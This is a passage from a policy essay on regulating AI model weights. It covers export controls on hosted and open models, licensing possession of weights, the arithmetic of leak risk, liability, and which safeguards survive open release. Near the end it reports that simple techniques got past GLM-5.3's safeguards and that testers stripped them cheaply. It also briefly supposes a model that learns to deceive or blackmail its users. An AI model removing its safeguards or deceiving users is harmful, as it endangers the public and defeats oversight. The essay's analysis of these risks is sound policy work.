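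Commerce also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This is a weak basis for an order that also covered ordinary civilians in countries such as Canada and Japan. Commerce's other authority, a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology, is broader, but Commerce still had to show that access was an export.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The case was still pending a week later, and it is unclear whether the court ever ruled. Once Fable 5 returned, the company had much less reason to pursue the case, and courts often dismiss a case when the order it challenges is no longer in force. The old opinions on remote access may therefore still be the best guide to the law, though companies can no longer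 be sure that Commerce will follow them.

### Publishing weights is a transfer to everyone

Published weights are a larger gap in export controls than hosted models. A developer that publishes weights lets any foreign government or criminal group download a complete copy of the model, which is much more than Anthropic's customers ever received. The 2025 rule let developers do this freely, and US export controls generally do not cover information that is already public. The Commerce Department could make an exception for weights, as it did for files used to 3D-print guns.

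A licence to publish model weights would have to work differently from an ordinary export licence. When a company wants to send weights to a customer in India, officials can ask who the customer is, how it will protect the file and whether it might pass the file on. They can also attach conditions and punish the customer for breaking them. If the company wants to publish the weights instead, there is no particular customer to examine and nobody can enforce conditions on millions of anonymous downloaders, so officials can only examine the model and decide whether it is safe for anyone to have.

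China may be moving towards such a licence. In October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use them through a website, app or API. The draft is therefore closer on remote access to the American rule of 2025 than to the order against Anthropic.

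The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public, since a government cannot recall published files. But it also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that developers might need permission before they publish a model that uses a listed technology. It is hard to predict how strictly China would apply this. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called both for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance these aims.

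### The case for a test before release

A developer can fix a hosted model after release. Anthropic, for example, could withdraw Fable 5, add a filter and bring it back. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a week after publishing a model's weights can only warn people. Testing before release is therefore more important for open models than for closed ones, although the 2025 rule concentrated on closed ones. An essay in Tech Policy Press rejects a ban on open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

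The test would also have to be stricter for an open model than for a hosted one, because testers would have to measure what the model can do without safeguards instead of counting them in its favour.

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that fail. Anthropic has an interest in rules that its open-weight competitors would find harder to meet, but the proposal would bind Anthropic too.

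A test need not stop an industry from growing. China already requires a security assessment before a company offers an AI service to the public, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that developers had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. However, these reviews also enforce political censorship, so they don't show how well a government can test for dangerous abilities.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary review of new models, but the government has had more influence than "voluntary" suggests. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol first to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. Steptoe notes that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

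Senators have been negotiating a law that would give such decisions a firmer legal basis. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would apply only to the most capable models. Developers would have to design these models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

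The main negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. In September they had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants to require developers to work with government experts.

The right to go to court would fix one fault of the old encryption licences, but the bill would also need clear grounds for refusal and firm deadlines. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems sensible because the protections would also help developers who have no free speech claim but need a prompt and predictable answer.

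### What if a foreign developer publishes anyway?

An American law that stopped Meta from publishing a model would not stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing a similar one. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it promoted as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order. The marketing may have been, but the models must have been largely ready beforehand, because training them takes longer than a day or two.

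An August essay in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in America would probably not slow China, and would lead governments, universities and start-ups around the world to build on Chinese models instead. Many have already begun to. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, Chinese open models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. These figures come from one platform, whose customers may care more about price than other users do.

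In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, writes that strict American rules encouraged foreign alternatives to night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption, among other technologies. He also thinks that exporting freely would let American technology leak to China and Russia, and sees no clearly better option than innovating faster.

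The objection is strong against a ban on open models but weaker against a test. A test would block only the models that failed it, so American developers could still compete by releasing the others. It would matter most when an American model was the first to have a dangerous ability. If foreign developers needed six months to catch up, software companies could use that time to find and fix the flaws the model would have exploited. A delay is worth less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences usually take longer to develop. Once an equally dangerous foreign model is available, blocking the American one achieves very little.

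### Controlling chips and distillation

Governments can also try to slow foreign developers by controlling what they need to build a model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and buyers can't copy them. Only a few companies make the best ones, just as only a few factories made pseudoephedrine.

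The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended this into a worldwide system of quotas. Most countries outside the trusted group could each have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 high-end chips between 2025 and 2027, with larger amounts for data centres that met security standards. The bureau set the limits for these data centres about 12 months behind what it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. It aimed to delay competitors because it did not expect to stop them altogether.

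Chinese companies can get round a ban on buying chips by renting them in another country. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the hardware. The US government responded with a rule that took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to a qualifying American company.

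This rule has a firmer legal basis than the order against Anthropic. It controls what people may do with an American chip, so Commerce does not have to argue that renting computing power is itself an export. It will be harder to enforce, because a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary.

How much chip controls achieve is also uncertain. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed since the controls began, and argue that the controls pushed China to develop cheaper methods and its own chips. But the gap might have narrowed faster if Chinese developers had had unlimited American chips. The US government has also weakened the controls by allowing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the licence conditions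 for these sales are difficult to audit and enforce.

Distillation can partly make up for a developer's lack of chips, but the company that hosts the stronger model can defend against it. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes new defences that Anthropic introduced in October after reporting industrial-scale distillation. For example, users can no longer edit a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. By mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over distillation. Defences like Anthropic's work only while the model stays closed, because anyone with the weights can generate training data in private.

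Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most promising, because a chip maker or data centre is a known business that can lose its licence. Closed weights are another, as long as the developer keeps them secure. But a model that fits on a personal computer does not need restricted chips to run, and export controls do not apply to an American who already has a downloaded copy.

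## Can the possession of model weights be licensed?

A possession licence would govern how carefully a company keeps the weights it already has, whereas export controls apply only when weights change hands. Licensing could work for closed weights, which only a few companies hold, although an inspector can't count copies of a file the way ATF counts dynamite. It would be much less effective for weights that anyone can download, because most people who keep them leave little trace.

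### What a licence would require

Suppose a developer wants to run a closed model in a cloud company's data centre. Under a licence modelled on the American explosives permit, both companies would need approval if both could copy the model's weights. Customers who only send questions to the model would not need approval.

The regulator would first identify who can access the weights. This group would include the engineers who work with the file and the administrators who control its encryption keys, much as ATF counts a supervisor who keeps the keys to an explosives magazine. Everyone in the group would need a background check, and companies would have to report new staff before giving them access.

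For model weights, the equivalent of an explosives magazine is a group of machines that keep the file encrypted and release the key only to approved software. A chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, but some modern chips can do this in a protected area that the data centre's administrators cannot read. The company can also limit how fast data leaves these machines. At 10 megabits a second, a 1.5-terabyte file would take about two weeks to copy out, which gives staff time to notice. The limit would hardly affect customers, because a model's written answers contain very little data.

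Developers copy weights all the time, for example to make backups, supply another data centre or test a new version. A licence would require them to log where each copy is, who made it and when they destroyed it. An inspector could compare the log with the machines and with automatic records of who opened the file. But a thief's copy will not be in the log, so the inspector should also test the defences. GAO did this for radioactive sources by posing as a buyer. An inspector of weights could try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size and see whether anyone raised the alarm.

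The same problem affects theft reports and disposal. A company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed, so the duty to report should also cover unexplained transfers and suspicious access. When a company gives up a model, it can make the encrypted copies useless by destroying the only key while an inspector watches. But nobody can prove that an employee didn't save a decrypted copy earlier.

### How well do developers protect weights now?

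RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) described five levels of security, ranked by the attackers each could probably stop. Level 1 would probably stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 the most determined operations of the most capable states. RAND thought developers would need years of work and government help to reach level 5.

Outsiders know only part of what developers have done since. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The company aimed these mainly at criminals and ordinary insiders, and did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. The controls seem close to RAND's level 3, but this is the company's own account of its defences, and it is more than a year old.

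California's SB 53 has since made some disclosure compulsory, which is much less than a licence would require. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Duty under a possession licence | What SB 53 requires of a large developer |
|---|---|
| Vetted staff | No background checks, but the developer must explain how it guards against insiders |
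| Secure storage | A published description of how it secures unreleased weights, which it must then follow |
| Log of copies | Nothing |
| Theft reports | A report within 15 days, if the theft has caused death or injury |
| Inspection | No government inspection of the weights |
| Proof of deletion | Nothing |

SB 53's rule on theft is weaker than the one in explosives law. A quarry must report missing explosives within 24 hours, whether or not anyone has used them. If a criminal group copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell the state until the theft had injured someone, because SB 53 does not count it as an incident before then. The law's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury would not apply before then either.

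Legislators chose this limit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from Representative Trahan's office, would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. This seems the better rule, because the authorities can do most before a thief uses or publishes them.

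SB 53 also applies only to those who train frontier models. A cloud company that stores another company's weights has no duties under it, though a thief could steal the weights from either company. Developers can also remove details from what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They have good reason to, since a detailed public account of their defences would help attackers. A licensing authority could avoid this problem by examining the defences in private.

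The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity, but it does not require everyone who holds a copy to have a licence.

### The permits in the Ban Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would go much further than disclosure, permanently prohibiting AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on less powerful "advanced" systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place.

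Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The sponsors' summary sets the threshold for advanced AI at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's secretary could change this threshold as technology advances.

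Developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. Wilkins also reports that they would have to give the secretary complete access to their computer systems and premises, including data centres. This would give inspectors the access they would need under a possession licence. Senator Sanders's office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* adds that the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

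But the charter covers building and selling. As Stan describes it, a bank that kept a downloaded model for its own use would apparently not need a charter, so the bill is closer to a factory licence than to a possession licence.

Under the bill, an individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a company could face what they call "the corporate death penalty". Wilkins mentions ten-year bans on working in the industry. Penalties this severe require clear definitions, and at least one part of the bill looks too vague. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. An ordinary chatbot can write a convincing lie, so the department would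 have to say what kind of deception counts.

Permits had been proposed before this bill. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, drafted a model law that combined permits with monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers. The blogger thezvi examined the draft at length in *RTFB*.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won the midterm elections, and Wilkins reports that the bill is gaining support, though moderate Democrats have not committed to it. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. If it became law, Mark and Scher expect the rules on how agencies make regulations to be the largest legal obstacle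 to any approval system.

### Why the number of holders matters so much

A licensing authority has to decide how many licences to grant, and each additional holder raises the chance of a leak. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in any year. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true risk. The chance that none of five holders leaks the weights in a given year is then 0.99^5, or about 95%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. For N holders, each with a chance p of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

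| Number of holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 18% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

To make 100 holders as safe as five, the authority would have to cut each holder's risk from 1% to 0.05%.

The same arithmetic applies to explosives, but the consequences differ. If 100 quarries each store a tonne of explosives, and each has a 1% chance of losing its whole stock to thieves in a year, thieves will take one tonne a year on average. That is serious, but the other 99 tonnes are still secure, and the thieves can't copy the tonne they took. A second theft would do about as much harm as the first, so preventing it matters about as much.

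If 100 companies hold the same model's weights and one of them leaks the file, the thief gets the entire model. If the thief publishes it, everyone else has it too, and the other 99 companies' security no longer protects anything, so the first leak does nearly all the harm. If the thief keeps the weights secret, as a government probably would, a second leak to a terrorist group would still matter a great deal.

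The simple formula leaves out two things that have opposite effects. First, some holders are less secure than others, and a thief can look for the weakest. If four companies each have a 0.1% chance of a leak and a fifth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is just over 10%, and almost all of it comes from the fifth company. Second, holders' risks are not independent, because many holders use the same software. A single flaw might expose 20 companies at once, so leaks are concentrated in fewer years. For the same average risk per holder, a year with at least one leak is therefore less likely than the formula implies.

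These calculations support granting few licences and refusing any applicant with weak security, however good the other applicants' security is. The authority should also count sites as well as companies, since a thief could target any of the data centres where a developer keeps its weights, and there may be 30 of them. Outside researchers could often work on the developer's machines instead of taking a copy.

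Licensing possession would leave a handful of companies in control of the most capable models, and everyone else would depend on them. A university might need a developer's permission to check that developer's safety claims. A licensing law could address this by giving approved researchers a right of access, but letting thousands of them keep copies would make a leak much more likely.

### Who can be found holding a public model?

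None of this helps with weights that are already public. In June 2026, the US government briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which ranked first among open-weight models on an independent index, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute. By the end of that month, anyone could download a model that matched Fable 5 on some tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives scores of 88.3 for K3 and 88.0 for Fable 5 on a test of computer tasks, but 43.5 and 53.3 on a set of very hard academic questions.

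K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each they would take up 1.4 terabytes, and iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes. That fits on a two-terabyte drive and would take about three and a half hours to download over a fast home connection of one gigabit a second.

Running the model well is much harder than storing it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them just to hold the weights. A user in the Hugging Face discussion *System requirements?* estimated that K3 needs at least 35 H100s, costing $875,000 to $1.4 million, but this appears to assume a full byte per weight. Featherless' *How to run Kimi K3 locally* describes a smaller setup of two servers with newer chips, normally eight in each.

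A patient user can run K3 without these chips. The model uses only 104 billion of its weights, or about 52 gigabytes, for each token. Featherless calculates that a server with ordinary memory, which can read 576 gigabytes a second, could produce at most 11 tokens a second, or roughly eight words. The actual speed would be well below that. This is too slow for most businesses, but someone who wanted answers to a few dangerous questions could leave it running overnight. Hobbyists already run heavily compressed versions of an earlier Kimi model on machines that cost around $4,000.

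How easily the authorities could find a holder of model weights depends on what the holder does with them. Companies that sell access to K3 are easy to find because they advertise it. A regulator could license them, inspect them and make them keep customer records.

A company that runs K3 privately on rented chips is harder to identify. The cloud provider knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but thousands of customers rent similar numbers for other models and for scientific work. The provider usually can't tell which model is running without looking at the customer's data, which customers pay to keep private. Large chip purchases are also weak evidence that a company is running K3, because the buyer may use the chips for something else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes tracking AI chips and their use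 to enforce limits on training. Tracking chips is more promising for that purpose, because training takes far more than the 16 chips that can run K3.

Hosting sites could provide records of who downloaded the file. These would identify some companies and careless individuals, but other people will have hidden their IP address, used an unofficial copy or copied the file from a friend's drive. A download record also doesn't show whether the person still has the file. If someone keeps K3 on a drive at home and never runs it, the police could find it only by searching the home.

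A law could still require everyone with a copy of K3 to delete it or apply for a licence. Most businesses would obey, since they have lawyers and care about their reputations, but the people who stopped using the model would mostly be those who had never meant any harm. The government would not know how many others had ignored the law, as with New York's register of military-style rifles.

### Is it fair to punish possession?

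Some legal scholars object to possession offences even when the police can enforce them. In *Policing Possession* (2001), Markus Dubber argues that these offences let the state lock up people it considers dangerous without proving that they have done anything harmful. The offences are also easy to prosecute, because prosecutors need no victim or witness to the harm and often only have to show that the police found the item on the defendant.

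Andrew Ashworth's *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011) argues that these offences are unfair because the holder may never decide to hurt anyone, and the law should treat people as able to make that choice for themselves. The unfairness is greater when the offence carries a long sentence but requires little proof of guilt. In 2007, for example, the English Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men for possessing a stun gun that they had mistaken for a torch.

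One reply is that a dangerous thing puts other people at risk whatever its holder intends. A quarry owner who leaves dynamite in an unlocked shed may mean no harm, but a thief can still steal the dynamite. Punishing the owner does not require a prediction about the owner's character, because leaving the shed unlocked was already wrong. A licence makes this fairer by telling people in advance what they must do and giving them a way to comply.

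Another argument for restricting possession is that if one attack could kill thousands of people, a prison sentence afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention. This argument is sound but needs a limit, because many ordinary things can help a murderer. It is most convincing when an item greatly increases what an attacker can do and few people have a good reason to own it. AI models adapted to make child abuse images easily meet the second condition. Britain's offence of possessing such a model also protects people who had no reason to suspect what they had.

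These replies are strong enough for closed frontier weights. The companies that hold them chose to enter a risky business, know what they have, and could endanger millions of people through carelessness. The law can fine these companies or withdraw their licences, and reserve prison for people who steal weights or knowingly hide a leak.

The arguments for punishing possession are much weaker for a student with a copy of K3. Dubber's objection is especially strong here, because the police would mostly find the file on computers they had seized for other reasons. The charge would then fall on people they already suspected, while other holders went free. The comparison with the unlocked shed also fails, since a thief doesn't need to steal a file that anyone can download. One more copy adds almost nothing to the danger from other people, so the only remaining reason to punish the student is what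 the student might do with it.

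## Can the law regulate what people do with weights instead?

The law could let a student keep a copy of K3 and punish only harmful uses of the model. This would suit the great majority of users, who never hurt anyone, and courts could apply existing crimes without having to define a dangerous model. But punishment comes after the harm, so it gives little protection against an attack that could kill thousands of people. Governments can add checks on how people use models, though most work only while somebody controls access to the weights.

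### The case for use rules

Most work that people do with open-weight models is routine. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's summary of a congressional report, reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Under a possession licence, Airbnb would have to ask permission to keep these models, whereas a use rule would affect the company only if it used them to do harm.

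Harm is also easier to define than capability. A court can look at what happened to decide whether someone broke into a hospital's computers, but a regulator has no equally dependable way to decide whether a model could help with a break-in.

Legislatures have already written most of the necessary offences. Breaking into a computer has been a federal crime in the United States since the 1980s, whether the offender uses K3, a hosted model or no AI at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal too. Regulating use also raises fewer free speech problems than requiring a licence to publish, because developers don't need permission to release a model.

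A use rule can make people pay for harm as well as send them to prison. The obvious defendant is the person who misused the model, but the law could also hold a developer responsible for a careless release. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that September. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid disasters, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If they failed and a disaster followed, the state's attorney general could have sued them. The bill was attractive because developers know their own models well, and the threat of a lawsuit would have given them a reason to use that knowledge.

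### When does liability stop working?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) examines when the threat of a lawsuit is enough to control risk. He compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability usually costs less to run, because courts get involved only after something goes wrong, but any of the other three factors can make it fail.

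Suppose a careless release carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $50 million would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth its cost. But a developer with $2 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $20 million. If the victims have an even chance of tracing the attack to its model, the expected loss falls to $10 million. Either way, the developer saves money by skipping the precaution. In general, its incentive to prevent the attack is p × q × the smaller of the damage and its assets, where p is the chance of the attack and q is the chance that the victims win their case.

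Shavell was writing about accidents, so the argument applies most directly to careless developers, hosts and software companies. An attacker wants the harm, and may have no assets to lose. The law can threaten attackers with prison, but this deters only those who expect the police to catch them.

Police often fail to catch cyberattackers, who can work through other people's computers and live in countries that won't extradite them. In the autumn of 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so knowing which model was used does not identify the attacker.

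Few hackers could pay for the damage either, but much of it is financial, and victims can recover some of their losses through backups and insurance. Liability can also encourage software companies to fix flaws, since they would have to pay for their customers' losses and they know their own code better than any regulator does. Regulators can better judge what attackers' models can do, because they can test many companies' models and draw on secret intelligence.

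A biological attack meets all three of Shavell's conditions for failure. No person or company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions of people. The attacker might also escape. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect for the anthrax letters, and anthrax does not spread from person to person. A contagious disease could be harder to trace, because the first known patients may live far from where the attacker released it. Finally, a developer may know less about the danger than a government does, because it may employ only a few virologists and governments hold classified findings about pathogens that they cannot share widely.

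Compulsory insurance can help with the first problem, as it does for drivers. American nuclear operators must also buy insurance and share the cost of a serious accident, up to a legal limit. An AI developer could do the same, and an insurer might insist on better safeguards before covering a model. But an insurer would struggle to set a premium for an open-weight model, because neither it nor the developer can see who is using the copies. The damage from the worst attacks would also exceed any realistic limit.

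Governments can combine these approaches. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), shows that regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while liability is too weak when injurers can't pay or escape a lawsuit. Using both is therefore generally better than relying on either alone. For AI, that suggests leaving fraud and most other everyday misuse to the courts, and adding direct controls for attacks whose harm no court could remedy.

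### Regulating the company instead

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such controls should focus on either uses or models. They propose regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead.

The first objection to use rules is that some dangers arise before anyone uses a model. A model might learn during training to deceive people, and its users would have little chance of noticing. A rule requiring users to be careful makes no sense if the model might blackmail them. Legislators would also have to predict the harmful uses of a technology whose uses keep changing.

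Rules on use can be burdensome too. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required companies to write a risk plan and an impact assessment whenever they used AI for decisions that could materially affect someone's access to things such as jobs, loans or health care. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

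This is a good objection to rules that make every user fill in forms in advance. It is a much weaker objection to a law that punishes people for breaking into computers, because that law requires nothing of the business with the vacancy.

Rules that depend on a model's properties have different faults. A threshold based on training compute misses abilities that come from giving a model more time to work on a problem, or from running dozens of small models together. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did better on hard problems by working through them at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under SB 1047. If the threshold were based on dangerous abilities instead, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

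Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to any developer whose yearly spending on research into advanced general-purpose AI exceeds a threshold, such as $1 billion. They compare this to banking, where a failure in the company can make a safe product dangerous overnight. The law would then cover risks that no rule about models would reach, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a valuable training method. It would also not need to define what counts as a new model, because a company could report any dangerous abilities it had found at regular intervals and major decisions as they came up.

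A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. Frontier developers are also so few that the split would be obvious.

The proposal suits a period when only a few companies make the weights, much as drug regulators could watch the nine factories that made pseudoephedrine. It does little about people who already have a copy, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. They write that strict limits on use and possession might be necessary if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, but that these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They say "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate such models. They support heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help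 no matter which model an attacker used.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention controls purpose

Chemical weapons raise a similar problem, because many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

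For example, a waterworks can keep chlorine to disinfect drinking water. If an army puts the same chlorine in a bomb, it becomes a chemical weapon. The criterion also covers chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists. Attackers used an unlisted Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and their purpose made it a chemical weapon. Member countries added this family of agents to the lists the following year.

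Inspectors can't directly observe what a chemical is intended for, so the treaty supports the criterion with declarations and inspections. It sorts the chemicals that most need watching into three lists. The strictest list contains agents such as sarin, which have hardly any peaceful uses, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The loosest contains chemicals such as phosgene, which factories use in large amounts to make plastics, and a plant must be declared only if it makes more than 30 tonnes of one of them a year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared plants and compare what they find with the declarations.

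Quantities help inspectors judge purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs very little nerve agent, so it could not easily explain a store of several hundred kilograms. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

This system is weakest for the most common chemicals. So many people use chlorine, for example, that no inspectorate could account for all of it. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018.

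General-purpose models are more like chlorine than sarin, because they have many legitimate uses. A law could borrow the criterion by letting people hold any model for any purpose except prohibited ones, such as attacking computers or making weapons. But an inspector could not infer purpose from quantity, because a translator and a hacker each need only one copy of K3. The inspector would need other evidence, such as what the holders ask the model or what they have trained it to do.

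### Which checks survive the release of weights?

The company that hosts a model is best placed to see what people ask the model. It can run each request and answer through a classifier, a separate program that looks for signs of misuse, and it can choose its customers in advance. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar.

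Monitoring burdens honest customers, because a host has to inspect their private work and sometimes blocks it by mistake, as Hugging Face's staff found. But it also gives the law something like the OPCW's inspectors, because the host can see misuse and a regulator can hold the host to account.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can still require the companies that host the model to monitor their customers, but a customer who objects can move to a host in another country or run the model privately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that monitoring, classifiers and bans on users "cannot be universally applied" after release.

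Cloud providers could check the people who rent their chips, as banks check people who open accounts. A provider would confirm who the customer was, ask what the chips were for, and refuse or report a customer whose answers made no sense. This check would still partly work after weights were released, because few people own enough hardware to run a model like K3 well. But a customer could pass it by using a fake company, as GAO's investigators did with radioactive material. The check would also miss anyone who runs a smaller model at home.

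Developers can also build safeguards into the model itself, so that every copy includes them, but the holder of a copy can remove them. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Yet Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

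According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the congressional report, testers removed the safeguards more thoroughly for an estimated $4,400. GLM-5.3 then refused between 3% and 6% of harmful requests, down from about 95%.

A more durable safeguard would be to publish a model that never had the dangerous knowledge. Anthropic has pointed to its research with the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as one promising way to make open models safer. Leaving knowledge out could work for pathogens, because few users need to know how to make them more dangerous. It is less promising for cyberattacks, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to find and fix flaws. Someone with the right data could also train the knowledge back in.

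| Check | While the weights are closed | After the developer publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by the host | Covers every customer | Covers only customers of hosts that monitor |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Cover companies that rent chips to run the model | Cover people who rent chips, but not those with their own |
| Refusals trained into the model | Work imperfectly, but the developer can improve them | Work until someone removes them |
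| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Works | Works until someone trains it back in |
| Criminal law | Works if the police find the offender, and the host's records can help | Works if the police find the offender, often without such records |

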